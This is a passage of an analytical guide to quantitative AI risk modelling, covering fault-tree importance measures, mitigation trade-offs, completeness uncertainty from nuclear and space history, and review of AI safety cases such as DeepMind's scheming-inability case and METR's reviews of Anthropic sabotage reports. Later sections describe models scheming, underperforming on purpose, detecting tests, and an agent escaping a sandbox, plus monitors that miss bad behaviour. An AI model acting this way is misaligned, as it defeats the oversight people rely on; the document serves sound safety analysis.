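
The Fussell-Vesely figures add up to more than 100% (179%) because each pathway needs at least two events and counts towards the figure for each of them. Pathway A, for example, counts towards both S and O. Making any one of a pathway's events impossible removes the whole pathway, so a manager can't add the figures for two measures to find their combined effect.

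The two measures rank the events differently. T comes third by Fussell-Vesely importance because theft is already unlikely, which leaves little risk to remove. But if theft became certain, the total risk would rise more than fivefold. A manager who saw only the 19% might move staff from the security team to the safety team and add far more risk than she removed. Davis, Denning and Saltos, in a report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), likewise use one measure to find the most valuable improvements and the other to find what most needs to stay reliable.

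W has the same risk achievement worth as T. In a year when somebody is certain to misuse a comparable open-weight model, the total is 20.5%. Improving hosted safeguards or weight security can't change that total.

These figures shouldn't settle the decision on their own. NRC's *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* notes that different importance measures give different insights, and that an expert panel makes the final judgement about which equipment matters most. The figures also assume perfect mitigations, and almost no mitigation is perfect. O is the only event whose removal would by itself bring the risk within the illustrative limit of 1% a year, but removing it would mean making every power and water company invulnerable, which no developer can do.

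### Comparing two plans

Suppose the developer can afford one of two realistic plans. The first cuts S tenfold, and the second halves O and cuts K tenfold.

Under the first plan, the chance that an attacker has a capable model falls from 15.3% to 6.9%. Outside defences still fail a fifth of the time, so the remaining risk from attackers is 1.4%. The internal agent adds 0.6%, for a total remaining risk of 2.0%.

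Under the second plan, an attacker still has a capable model in 15.3% of years, but outside defences fail only a tenth of the time, so the annual risk from attackers is 1.5%. Better containment lowers the annual risk from the internal agent to 0.06%, which brings the total to 1.6%.

The second plan does better because it acts on all four pathways, while S affects only A. Displacement widens the gap because, under the earlier assumptions, people who leave the hosted service for an open-weight model add back 0.6 points. The pathway figures then total 2.6% for the first plan and 1.7% for the second.

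However, the second plan relies on companies that the developer doesn't control. If their defences don't improve, the plan leaves 3.1%, which is much worse than the first. Ignoring displacement, O has to fall from 0.2 to about 0.12 before the second plan is better. Before committing, the developer might therefore ask several utilities how quickly they could install updates.

If the developer carries out both plans, the total risk falls to 0.75%. Alone, the first plan would cut the risk by 1.7 percentage points and the second by 2.1, but together they cut it by only 2.9. The separate reductions add up to more than the original risk. They overlap because stronger outside defences reduce the harm from each failure of the hosted safeguards, so preventing a failure reduces the risk by less. The developer should therefore recalculate the value of every remaining measure each time it chooses one.

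The combined plan is barely within the 1% limit. If the hosted safeguards fail at the pessimistic rate of 9%, the total risk is about 1.1%, which is over the limit. The shared containment flaw described earlier would also add about 0.6 percentage points.

### Attackers who choose

Because an attacker can choose his route, the average strength of the defences can be misleading. Suppose three routes lead to the same target, and two equally expensive plans would leave him these chances of success:

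| | Route 1 | Route 2 | Route 3 | Picks at random | Picks the easiest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthen routes 1 and 3 | 2% | 9% | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| Even out all three | 5% | 4% | 3% | 4% | 5% |

An attacker who picks a route at random has the same average chance of success under each plan. An attacker who knows the defences will take the easiest route, so making the routes equally hard nearly halves his chance of success. Under the first plan, he would still succeed 9% of the time even if the developer blocked route 1 completely.

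Real attackers are somewhere between the two, because they often don't know which defence is weakest and don't all have the resources to use the same routes. The developer should therefore compare the routes that each type of attacker can use.

D limits what the developer can achieve against attackers who can run an open-weight model. Once the developer's service and weights are harder to exploit than somebody else's model, further hardening won't stop these attackers, though it may still stop less capable people. Better outside defences help against both groups. The same reasoning applies to the utilities, since an attacker may look for the one that never installs its updates.

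### Where the numbers could come from

The example's probabilities are invented. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* sets out a way to estimate real ones in six steps:

1. Choose scenarios. For cyberattacks, combining lists of attackers, targets and types of attack gives 560 possibilities, from which the researchers keep a small representative set.
2. Break each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that each step succeeds, and the damage from a successful attack.
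3. Estimate these quantities for attackers who don't use AI, mainly from past incidents and other statistics.
4. Choose measurable indicators of what an AI system can do, which in practice mostly means benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks).
5. Ask experts how each quantity would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty. The experts answer alone, discuss their reasons and then answer again.
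6. Combine the answers by Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws values from the experts' ranges and calculates a total each time. This gives a range of possible totals.

The researchers also tested whether a reviewer would notice bad inputs. They gave a cybersecurity expert 12 probabilities to check, three of which they had falsified, and he objected to all three. This is reassuring, but the test involved only one expert and one set of numbers.

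In this method, the expected damage per year is the product of the four quantities in step 2. Suppose 50 gangs each make 10 attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success costs $2 million. The expected damage is $50 million a year. If AI raises the attempts per gang to 15 and the success rate to 12%, the expected damage rises to $180 million. A defender can estimate the effect of a mitigation by changing whichever quantity it affects and recalculating.

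*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine scenarios, from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable states. It finds that the AI systems of October 2025 increased the expected damage in seven of them, most of all in phishing. The estimates fell in the other two, espionage and ransomware against large companies. The researchers attribute this partly to a belief that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, and partly to the estimation method, which gave narrower ranges than the original figures had.

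They also looked for the steps of an attack where AI helps most. In their summary, they list getting into the victim's network, running malicious code there, and doing the final damage, such as encrypting files. In their detailed results, they add moving between the victim's machines and gaining extra permissions. The pattern varied a lot between scenarios, and at some steps AI appeared to lower the chance of success.

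The best place for a barrier is the step that the defender can make much harder for the least money, which may not be the step that accounts for most of the increase in risk. Suppose an attack needs two steps, and AI raises the chance of success from 10% to 20% at the first and from 50% to 60% at the second. By the researchers' method, the first step accounts for 79% of the increase. But making either step impossible would prevent the attack, so each has a Fussell-Vesely importance of 100%.

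The estimates are shaky. Human experts assessed only one of the nine scenarios, ransomware against small companies, and only nine of the 43 experts approached took part. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers used an AI model that played five different experts. For the scenario both groups assessed, the humans' estimate of the increase in total risk was in places more than ten times as high as the AI's. A difference that large could easily exceed the effect of a mitigation.

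Murray and colleagues also assume that attackers have full use of the AI system, as if safeguards never worked, and they leave out new defences. The published models therefore can't be used to estimate the benefit of better hosted safeguards. The researchers suggest multiplying the results by the chance that an attacker gets unrestricted access, which is roughly what S does in the four-pathway example. They advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers but think the results can help to set priorities. The nine scenarios also don't add up to a total for all cyber risk, because the researchers had to define each one narrowly enough to estimate.

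### When the developer can't afford everything

No company can afford a strong barrier on every pathway, but a developer only needs to keep the total remaining risk within the limit, and it can work backwards from that limit. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* similarly recommends translating a general limit into one for each scenario, then working out how strong the mitigations must be.

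Suppose the developer expects to halve O, and divides its limit of 1% among the four pathways:

| Pathway | Share of the limit | What it requires once O is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3% | Cut S from 0.2 to 0.06 |
| B | 0.3% | Cut T from 0.04 to 0.03 |
| C | 0.2% | Cut K from 0.1 to 0.033 |
| D | 0.2% | Nothing more |

None of these changes is as demanding as a tenfold cut, and several moderate improvements may well be easier to make than one extreme one. However, the shares add up to the whole limit, which leaves no room for displacement or for pathways that nobody has found, so a careful developer would aim for a total below the limit.

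If money is still short, the developer can rank measures by how much risk they remove per dollar and do the best ones first. The cost of each measure should include maintenance, since safeguards that nobody maintains will gradually fail.

The developer then has to accept whatever risk remains, and it should do so in writing. For D, the record might read:

> We accept a risk of up to 0.2% a year from misuse of other developers' open-weight models. We can't withdraw those models, and we have funded all the patching help that the utilities can use. The board approved this on the advice of the head of risk, who does not report to the product team. The approval expires in six months, or sooner if a stronger open-weight model appears.

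A blank row in the matrix contains none of this, and it gives no date by which anyone must review the risk. But even a good record shows only that the company accepted the risk. The people who depend on the power grid had no say, which is a good reason for a regulator to set the limit.

If even the best affordable plan leaves the risk above the limit, the developer should narrow what it does or decline to proceed. It could offer the model only to vetted customers. If that cut the chance of an attempt at misuse from 0.5 to 0.1 a year, the risk from pathway A would fall from 2.0% to 0.4%. Some experts would take the decision away from the company. In a survey by Uuk and colleagues, between 51% and 78% of experts, depending on the risk, agreed that it would be effective to have a third party set red lines that trigger an immediate halt.

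Declining to release the model may not be enough. Without a hosted service, A disappears, but B, C and D still add up to 1.8%. If the developer also stops using its agents, 1.2% remains, because thieves can still take the weights. Only deleting every copy of the weights reduces the total to 0.4%, all of it from D.

Managers may reply that a less careful rival would take their place. They could be right, but they should estimate this displacement as they would any other. If they think the model's benefits justify a risk above 1%, they should argue openly for a higher limit rather than lower their estimates until the plan fits. Both arguments are easier to judge before training starts, when there are no new weights to steal and the developer hasn't yet spent the money.

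## Estimating what the analysis has missed

The invented developer's combined plan leaves a risk of 0.75% a year, but that figure covers only the pathways in its fault tree, and there may be others.

*Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017), written for the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, separates this problem from two others. *Parameter uncertainty* is uncertainty about the numbers, such as whether the chance that thieves take and misuse the weights (T) is 0.04 or 0.08. *Model uncertainty* is uncertainty about how to represent events, such as whether the hosted safeguards can fail partly or only completely. *Completeness uncertainty* is uncertainty about risk from causes that the analysis leaves out, whether or not anyone has recognised them, so widening the range for T doesn't account for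 a pathway missing from the tree.

### Omissions that somebody has noticed

Analysts leave some things out on purpose, because they lack a method or the time to analyze them, or because they suspect they don't matter. Drouin and colleagues expect analysts to justify that suspicion. Sometimes one sentence is enough, such as that an avalanche can't hit a power plant in the middle of a desert. But a reason that holds for a reactor at full power may not hold during a shutdown, so the analyst has to repeat the check for each mode of operation. An AI developer should do the same for each stage of a model's lifecycle.

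If the omitted event is possible, the analyst can try a bounding estimate, which assumes the worst credible outcome and the highest credible likelihood. Suppose a developer has left out the theft of a retired model from a backup tape. The developer is confident that the chance that thieves will take and misuse the model is at most 0.1% a year. In the worst case, the outside defences are certain to fail, so the chance of catastrophe is also at most 0.1% a year.

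Drouin and colleagues would leave out an accident sequence only if it contributes less than 1% of the total risk. The backup tape contributes nearly 3% of the developer's total risk of 3.65%, so it can't be left out on this estimate. The developer can then try a less extreme estimate, using the usual 0.2 for the probability that outside defences fail. The tape's risk is then 0.02%, or about half a percent of the total, and the tape can stay out of the tree.

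The omitted sequences must also total less than 5%, which leaves room for at most nine omissions the size of the backup tape. Without this second limit, an analyst could slice one large pathway into pieces small enough to ignore. The guidance also requires analysts to calculate the chance that the operators would stop an accident, so they can't dismiss the accident just because the operators might succeed.

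None of this works for omissions that nobody has noticed. For those, the guidance relies on safety margins and on a programme of monitoring, feedback and corrective action.

### The Reactor Safety Study and Three Mile Island

The nuclear industry began to worry about completeness in the 1970s. In 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission started a study of reactor accidents that would add up the probabilities of a great many chains of component failures, which nobody had done for a whole plant before. Hanauer, who worked on reactor safety for the commission, asked, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?", according to ANS's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*.

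The NRC published the final version, the *Reactor Safety Study*, in October 1975. Norman Rasmussen's team estimated that a reactor core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation. In its press release, the NRC put the chance that a person living near a plant would die in a reactor accident at one in five billion a year.

Members of Congress had misgivings, and in 1977 the NRC appointed a group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the work. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) called the method sound but the error bounds "greatly understated". They couldn't tell whether the estimates were too high or too low. Rasmussen's team had not accounted for operators improvising during an accident, which made the risk look too high, and had treated common-cause failures inadequately, which probably made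 it look too low. The reviewers were also unconvinced that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by people contributed as little to the risk as Rasmussen's team claimed.

They also thought that no fault tree or event tree could be complete in a mathematical sense. An analyst could at most show, with reasonable assurance, that only small contributions to the risk were missing.

The industry disagreed about the direction of the error. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argued that the study's average estimate was most likely 12 times too high and, at worst, too low by a factor of less than 4. But it also found the error bars too small by a factor of 13.

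In January 1979, the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary and said it no longer considered the overall risk estimate reliable. Ten weeks later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down.

Rasmussen's team had modelled disturbances to normal running, small coolant leaks and human error, and had concluded that all three were important. All three occurred at Three Mile Island, where a disturbance shut the reactor down, a relief valve stuck open and let coolant escape, and the operators cut back the emergency cooling. It would therefore be unfair to say that the team had overlooked such an accident. Lewis and colleagues had complained the previous September that NRC's research and regulation didn't adequately reflect the team's findings.

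At Three Mile Island, the emergency cooling system worked, but the operators misread the situation and turned it down. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014), in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, blame the meltdown mainly on inadequate diagnostic equipment in the control room. Rasmussen's team hadn't included that cause when it estimated the chance that emergency cooling water wouldn't reach the core.

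So the gap was inside a box already on the diagram. The developer's tree has boxes like this too. Its figure for K, the chance that containment fails, comes from staged incidents in which a monitor missed some of the bad behaviour. If a confusing dashboard could lead staff to switch off a working monitor, that figure is too low, even though containment failure is in the tree. A search for omissions therefore has to check the causes of every basic event as well as look for new pathways.

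### The completeness factor

Everett and Dezfuli (2018), in *A Bayesian Solution to Incompleteness in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, propose a simple measure of how much is missing:

Completeness factor = modelled risk / total risk

If the factor for the four-pathway example is 0.6, the total risk is 3.65% / 0.6, or about 6.08%. The tree accounts for 3.65 percentage points, and causes outside the tree account for the other 2.43.

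This changes what a mitigation is worth. Cutting S, the chance that the hosted safeguards fail, tenfold lowers the modelled risk from 3.65% to 1.96%, a fall of 46%. If the unmodelled part stays at 2.43 points, the total falls from 6.1% to 4.4%, which is only 28%. (These figures ignore the few years in which a listed and an unlisted pathway would both run to their end.)

The completeness factor also falls, to 1.96 / 4.4, or 0.45, because the developer has reduced only the risk it had identified. Its ability to find pathways has not worsened. If it kept using 0.6, it would divide 1.96% by 0.6 and report a total of 3.3%, wrongly counting a reduction in risks it has never identified.

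Sometimes it would deserve some of that credit. Benjamin and colleagues point out that engineers usually respond to an accident with changes that protect against more than a repeat of it. The Space Shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003 because foam had damaged its wing during launch. NASA then began to photograph each shuttle in orbit to look for damage, and the photographs could also reveal damage from tiny meteoroids. Better instruments after Three Mile Island similarly helped operators with many kinds of accident. Better safeguards on a hosted service are much narrower, so 4.4% is probably closer to the truth than 3.3%.

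Broad measures therefore deserve more credit than the fault tree gives them. Suppose half of the unlisted risk comes from attacks that the outside defences might stop. The developer compares better hosted safeguards with a plan that strengthens containment tenfold and helps the utilities, but the utilities manage only to lower their chance of failure from 0.2 to 0.14:

| | Listed pathways | Unlisted pathways | Total |
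|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 3.65% | 2.43% | 6.1% |
| Better hosted safeguards | 1.96% | 2.43% | 4.4% |
| Better containment and outside defences | 2.20% | 2.07% | 4.3% |

The hosted safeguards rank ahead of the other plan when only the listed pathways are counted, but slightly behind it when the unlisted ones are included. The difference is too small to be conclusive by itself, but it shows that omitting pathways can change the ranking of two plans as well as the total.

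Everett and Dezfuli start with what experience with similar systems has led people to believe about the total risk. Launch vehicles, for example, have never done much better than one failure in 200 launches, so a new design is unlikely to do better than one in 500, whatever its risk assessment shows. They then treat the assessment as evidence and use Bayes' theorem to update that belief, allowing for how complete the model probably is.

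In Everett and Dezfuli's illustration, the assessment gives an average failure probability of 10%, the earlier belief averages 30%, and the completeness factor averages 0.3. Their conference slides give an updated estimate of 32%. A manager who tolerates 20% would approve the system based on the assessment but reject it based on the updated estimate. However, the updated estimate is very close to the earlier belief, so the method's accuracy depends on how accurate that belief is.

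The factor can also exceed 1, in case the modelled figures are too pessimistic. This is sensible, but the factor can then mix two different errors, so that a pessimistic estimate for one pathway hides the omission of another.

### What past programmes suggest

NASA has funded work on how much of the risk an analysis tends to miss. Benjamin and colleagues looked for programmes where later experience showed how much risk the engineers had not known about or had underestimated.

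For the Shuttle, Benjamin and colleagues started from a study in which other researchers had used the late, mature risk model to estimate what the risk had been before each flight. The estimated chance of losing the crew on the first flight was about 1 in 12, while predictions made at various times had ranged from 1 in 35 to 1 in 10,000. Benjamin and colleagues then removed what NASA had learned from the Challenger and Columbia accidents and compared the results with and without those lessons. Uncrewed rockets had failed often enough for them to compare failure rates early and late in each programme.

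The last two columns below convert their ratios into completeness factors and apply them to the four-pathway example:

| Programme | Actual risk ÷ risk known or predicted at the time | Completeness factor | Example's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molniya and Soyuz rockets, early flights | About 10 | 0.1 | 36% |
| Nuclear reactors | 4 to 10 | 0.1 to 0.25 | 15% to 36% |
| Space Shuttle before its 25th flight | About 5 | 0.2 | 18% |
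| Space Shuttle before its 87th flight | About 3 | 0.33 | 11% |
| Atlas rocket, early flights | About 3 | 0.33 | 11% |
| Delta rocket, early flights | About 1 | 1 | 3.65% |

The Soviet Union developed Molniya and Soyuz under extreme time pressure. Delta did so well because its engineers started from Thor, an older rocket that had failed in five of its first ten launches, and replaced the parts that had proved unreliable.

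The reactor figure is the weakest. It comes from comparing the 1975 estimate of one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years with three accidents (Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima) in about 15,000 reactor-years. Three accidents are consistent with a true rate between about 1 in 24,000 and 1 in 1,700, a range that includes the original estimate. Chernobyl was also a Soviet design, while Rasmussen's team had studied American plants.

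Benjamin and colleagues use these cases to derive a guideline for the margin that engineers should add to the known risk of a new system. The margin is about equal to the known risk if the technology is familiar, managers put safety first and there is little time pressure. It rises to about four times the known risk if the technology is new, time is short and managers treat cost or schedule as at least as important as safety. In extreme cases it can reach nine times the known risk.

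A company that is scaling up a new technology while competing with several others seems to belong near the upper end. If the missed risk is four times the known risk, the factor is 0.2 and the developer's total is 18%. The developer chose a factor of 0.6, which is higher than the guideline allows for any new system, however well run.

There are good reasons not to apply the guideline mechanically. Most of the data come from space programmes, as Benjamin and colleagues acknowledge. One row of the guideline depends on how the Shuttle would have performed if its managers had put safety first, which nobody can observe. Rockets also don't face criminals looking for ways to make them fail, as AI systems do. The history is better evidence that large gaps are common than that any particular ratio applies to AI.

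### Comparing two lists

The developer can get some evidence from its own search, in which two teams worked separately. Suppose one team found 20 detailed pathways, the other found 15, and 10 appear on both lists.

The second team found 10 of the first team's 20, or half. If it found half of all the pathways that exist, its 15 must be half of 30. The general formula is:

Estimated total = first list × second list / number in common = 20 × 15 / 10 = 30

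Together the teams found 25 pathways (20 + 15 − 10), so about five of the estimated 30 are missing. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by tagging some, releasing them, and later checking how many of a second catch have tags.

With lists this short, the estimate is rough. If the teams had listed 12 pathways in common, the estimate would be 25 in all, with two missing from both lists. With eight in common, it would be 37 or 38, with 10 or 11 missing. The number in common also depends on which entries are treated as the same, so before anyone compares the lists, the developer needs a rule that two entries match only if the same barriers would stop both.

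A more serious problem is that the formula assumes the second team is no more likely to find a pathway the first team found than one the first team missed. People who think alike break this assumption, because they find the same obvious pathways and miss the same obscure ones. Suppose there are 60 pathways, 10 obvious and 50 obscure. Both teams find all the obvious ones, but the first team finds only 10 of the obscure ones and the second finds five, with one in common.

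The lists again contain 20 and 15 entries, now with 11 in common. The formula gives 20 × 15 / 11, or about 27. Since the teams have found 24 between them, they seem to have missed only three, but they have actually missed 36. The large overlap comes from the obvious pathways and reveals very little about the rest, so it is poor evidence of thoroughness.

Teams with very different methods can produce the opposite error. If one works through the developer's own functions and the other works backwards from the harm, their findings may overlap little because each looks where the other doesn't. The formula then overstates the number of missed pathways. Overstating that number is safer than understating it, and the developer should still prefer unlike teams because they find more. But neither team will find a pathway that both methods exclude, and the overlap between their findings won't reveal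 that it exists.

The estimate also counts pathways without weighting them by risk, so finding 25 out of 30 doesn't mean that the completeness factor is 25/30, or 0.83. The factor could be close to 1 if the five missing pathways are minor variants, or much lower if one of them is as large as A. Every team in the ammonia-store exercise found the most important events, which gives some hope that missing pathways tend to be small, but an ammonia store is much easier to analyze than a frontier AI model.

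### Whether to put a number on it for AI

In their 2026 paper on a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson and colleagues suggest that many current AI risk models may in effect give lower bounds. There are so many possible scenarios that any team has to pick a few, so its total risk estimate leaves out the rest. They think a lower bound can still help identify the main pathways or compare measures. It is much less suitable for showing that a system is safe or setting a threshold, because both require knowing how bad the risk could be.

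Nobody has an objective test for when a set of scenarios is sufficient. Coverage is only partial even in cybersecurity, which has well-established catalogues of attacks. For loss of control, there are no past catastrophes to check a list of scenarios against. Jackson and colleagues list as research priorities how to assess coverage and how to decide whether an estimate is a lower bound, a central figure or an upper bound. All this is expert opinion, since a workshop can't measure how much current models miss, but it agrees with what happened in older industries.

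It also supports the view that nobody should quantify completeness for AI. Everett and Dezfuli could start from decades of rocket launches. An AI developer has no similar record of catastrophes, so its factor would be a guess, and a manager who wanted approval could choose 0.9. Lewis and colleagues gave related advice in 1978. They wanted analysts with inadequate data to state the limits of their knowledge, without pressure to quantify the unquantifiable except by setting bounds.

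Leaving out the term for unlisted pathways doesn't avoid guessing their risk. An analyst who compares 0.75% with a limit of 1%, and adds nothing for those pathways, has set their risk to zero. In the slides, Everett and Dezfuli complain that people want to know the probability of failure, but ordinary risk assessment gives them only the probability of failure from known, modelled causes.

This reply seems right whenever somebody compares the result with a limit on total risk. But it doesn't require the developer to invent a precise factor. The developer can work out how complete the analysis would have to be for the decision to stand, and then consider whether anyone could defend the claim that it is that complete.

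The combined plan leaves 0.75%, so unlisted pathways must add no more than 0.25%. That requires a completeness factor of at least 0.75 after the mitigations. If the mitigations do nothing about unlisted pathways, the original list must have captured more than 90% of the risk. Of the programmes in the table, only Delta, with its inherited and improved parts, reached that level. Anyone who approves the plan is accepting that unlisted pathways add no more than 0.25%, even if they refuse to put a number on completeness.

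The developer probably can't defend it, but could say so and report "0.75% a year from the pathways we have listed" as a lower bound. (It is a lower bound only if the figures for the listed pathways aren't too high.) The developer could also aim for a larger margin. Drouin and colleagues describe NRC as giving the least scrutiny to results at about a tenth of the guideline, which for the developer would mean 0.1%. At that level, the total would stay within the limit even if the listed pathways made up only a tenth of the remaining risk.

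### Learning from surprises

Monitoring can reveal some of what the lists missed. The developer should record every incident and near miss, including attempts that a barrier stopped, and check whether each one matches an entry already on the lists. If 9 of 12 match in a year, a quarter were surprises. The share that matched isn't the completeness factor either, because near misses come mostly from frequent and visible pathways. But a rising share of surprises is a good reason to search again, and to look for a fix that covers more than the latest event.

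In the rocket programmes that Benjamin and colleagues studied, the chance of losing a vehicle typically halved after about 40 flights, because engineers removed each hidden cause of failure once it came to light. The researchers' guideline reduces the margin to zero only after at least 125 cycles of operation of the same or an equivalent system, with evidence that the risk has levelled off.

An AI developer that replaces its model every few months may never get that far with any one model. A year without surprises from one model is weak evidence about a more capable successor, which may find routes that the old one couldn't. The developer can carry over findings that don't depend on the model, such as how quickly the utilities install updates, but for everything else it should return to the larger margin with each major release.

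## Reviewing a mitigation analysis written by someone else

The invented developer calculates that its combined plan leaves a risk of 0.75% a year, within its limit of 1%. Someone outside the team now has to decide whether to believe that. It is tempting to read the document from start to finish and write down objections, but a well-organised analysis draws you into its own categories, and then its omissions are hard to notice. A better order is:

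1. Fix the claim and its scope.
2. Write your own list of pathways before you read the author's.
3. Compare the two lists.
4. Look for *defeaters*, which are reasons the argument could fail.
5. Build a *counter-case*, an argument that the evidence doesn't justify the conclusion.
6. Find out who accepted the remaining risk, and why.

Most of these steps appear in the April 2026 review of Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the review for three months, or roughly four person-months in total. Some had never worked on a safety case.

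### What exactly is the claim?

DeepMind's main claim was that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". The supporting argument covers only harm through scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals that its developer didn't intend. The reviewers took the broad wording to be deliberate, because DeepMind assumed that human oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. If they were right, the claim depends almost entirely on that oversight.

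Other parts of the claim were vague. The paper set no threshold for severe harm, so the reviewers had to choose their own. "Internal deployment" could have meant use within DeepMind or across Google, which has about 185,000 employees. DeepMind expected the case to hold for successor models within four months but specified no measurable sign that the case had expired, even though it was presumably working to improve planning and other abilities that also help a model scheme.

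The reviewers also couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on deployment or had published it as research. They judged it by the stricter standard of a deployment decision. This is reasonable for anyone thinking of relying on the paper, but some of their complaints, such as that it broke the formatting rules for safety cases, matter much less if it was only research.

A reviewer can send the analysis back at this point. The DeepMind reviewers say that with closer contact they might have rejected the case early and asked for the missing material before doing more work. The invented developer could make its claim clear enough to review by stating that, for the next six months and with the present models and agents, the listed pathways leave at most a 1% annual chance of an incident covered by the scope statement.

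### Comparing the lists

Your own list doesn't have to be as thorough as the developer's. A day spent working backwards from the harm should produce the main pathways, but it's important to finish before you see the other list. The DeepMind reviewers recommend this order to avoid bias, although they read the safety case before brainstorming their own pathways.

They still found a group of pathways that the case didn't address, in which an employee creates the danger by mistake. In one scenario, a researcher tests an agent in a sandbox that has a privileged account and open internet access. The agent collects credentials and establishes itself outside the company. Stealth and situational awareness would help it but aren't necessary. Three months later, OpenAI's agents got out of an evaluation and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had meant its tests to be offline, unlike the sandbox in the scenario,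 but both pathways start with a flawed test environment.

If a pathway appears only on your list, it is worth asking the author why. There may be a good reason, such as the scope excluding it. Any pathway that only the author listed is one your own search missed. You will need to keep both original lists for the two-list estimate.

It also helps to compare the analysis with its previous edition. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that the risk of Anthropic's models acting on their own in ways that contribute to a catastrophe was very low but not fully negligible. METR examined that argument in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), and the argument for a newer model in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). In May 2026, it also reviewed a section of another Anthropic report,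 on AI that automates research.

| METR's review | Pathways in Anthropic's report | What METR found missing or weak | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 9 | How complex an AI's actions would have to be to sabotage safety research or poison training data | Over successive drafts, significant issues fell from 6 to 3 and minor ones from 17 to 9 |
| March 2026 | 8 | Three pathways leaned on one assessment of the model's goals; another lacked a condition it depended on | Anthropic's revision removed 2 significant and 6 minor issues |
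| May 2026 | The section on automated research | AI that greatly speeds up research without fully automating it | METR still found the conclusion inadequately supported |

The March problem resembles a common-cause failure because one doubt weakened the arguments against three pathways: quiet underperformance on safety research, poisoned training data and sabotaged government decisions. Anthropic argued against all three partly by citing tests that had found no dangerous goals, but METR suspected that the model could tell it was being tested. A reviewer can find such dependencies by listing the evidence cited against each pathway and marking any item that appears more than once.

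Anthropic's report left out a condition in its argument about sabotage inside other AI companies. METR thought the argument would be much weaker if another major developer used Anthropic's model at scale, and it wanted the report to state the assumption that none did, as the 2025 edition had. The report also dropped one of the nine pathways listed in 2025, leaks that sabotage the developer. METR accepted that the remaining eight covered the risk and didn't discuss the removal. Anthropic may have had a good reason, but a developer that drops a pathway should explain why.

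An outsider often has little to compare. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) rated the published frameworks of 12 companies for SaferAI, using 65 criteria. The median score for risk identification, which included risk modelling (tracing how a risk turns into harm), was 16%. A company that combined the best practices of all 12 would get only 47% in that category. Most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

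These scores are for written commitments, so a company may do better or worse in practice. The scoring also involves judgement and uses criteria from SaferAI's own proposed framework, so a score of 16% doesn't mean that a company has found 16% of its pathways. It suggests that a reviewer will usually have to ask for the pathway analysis, because the company's public framework won't contain it.

### Looking for defeaters

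Suppose the invented developer claims that containment fails 1% of the time, based on a test in which its monitor missed 1 of 100 staged incidents. A log of 20 real incidents, 5 of which the monitor missed, would be a *rebutting* defeater because it suggests that the claim is false. Evidence that the staged incidents were unusually obvious would be an *undercutting* defeater because the test would no longer support the claim, though the claim might still be true.

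A reviewer can find defeaters by going through the argument one step at a time and imagining that the step's conclusion is false while everything offered in support of it is true. Two reviewers of DeepMind's case each took one branch of the argument, then criticised each other's work. They listed 20 defeaters, half of which DeepMind had already stated. For example, DeepMind acknowledged that an AI might act too fast for its overseers, that companies might save money by overseeing AI less strictly than they oversee people, and that DeepMind's own tests might be too specific. It considered these limits important but still expected the case to hold in the near future.

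The most important defeaters concern the premise that severe harm requires both situational awareness and stealth at the level of the best humans. DeepMind supported the stealth requirement by comparing AI with employees. It argued that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over their companies, so an AI under similar oversight would need similar skill. The safety case cites "threat modelling and examples" for this, but the reviewers found only a short paragraph.

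The CrowdStrike and Knight Capital failures weaken this premise, though both were honest mistakes. They also suggest that a misaligned model could cause severe harm through a deliberate fault that looks like an honest mistake, since such a fault might get through the same checks.

The reviewers briefly mention a third case that fits better. In January 2008, the French bank Société Générale revealed that its trader Jérôme Kerviel had built up unauthorised positions that cost it €4.9 billion. He acted deliberately and hid his trades, and the loss was well above the reviewers' threshold. It is debatable whether he had "top human-level" stealth, since the bank had missed several warnings. Together, the three cases make DeepMind's stealth threshold look too high, but they don't show that a model could do severe harm with no stealth.

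The other half of DeepMind's argument is that Gemini lacks at least one of the two abilities. The reviewers would prefer evidence that it lacks both, because then it still couldn't cause severe harm if only one turned out to be necessary. That evidence wouldn't help with the badly configured sandbox, where neither ability is necessary.

### Building a counter-case

A developer can answer a long list of doubts one by one without dealing with the main problem. Reviewers can instead collect the serious doubts into a counter-case, which is a single argument, with its own evidence, that the developer hasn't justified its conclusion. A counter-case doesn't have to prove that harm will happen. The reviewers of DeepMind's case wrote three counter-cases.

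**The tests don't show that the abilities are absent.** DeepMind ran 11 tests of situational awareness, but nine of them checked whether the model would notice that it had to change a configuration file, so the reviewers counted about three distinct tests. A model might also fail a test because it uses tools poorly or underperforms on purpose.

An invented example shows how much the number of independent tests matters. Suppose a model without an ability always fails a test, while a model with it fails 60% of the time for unrelated reasons. If a reviewer starts out 50% confident that the ability is absent, her confidence should be only 82% after the model fails three independent tests, but 99.6% after it fails 11.

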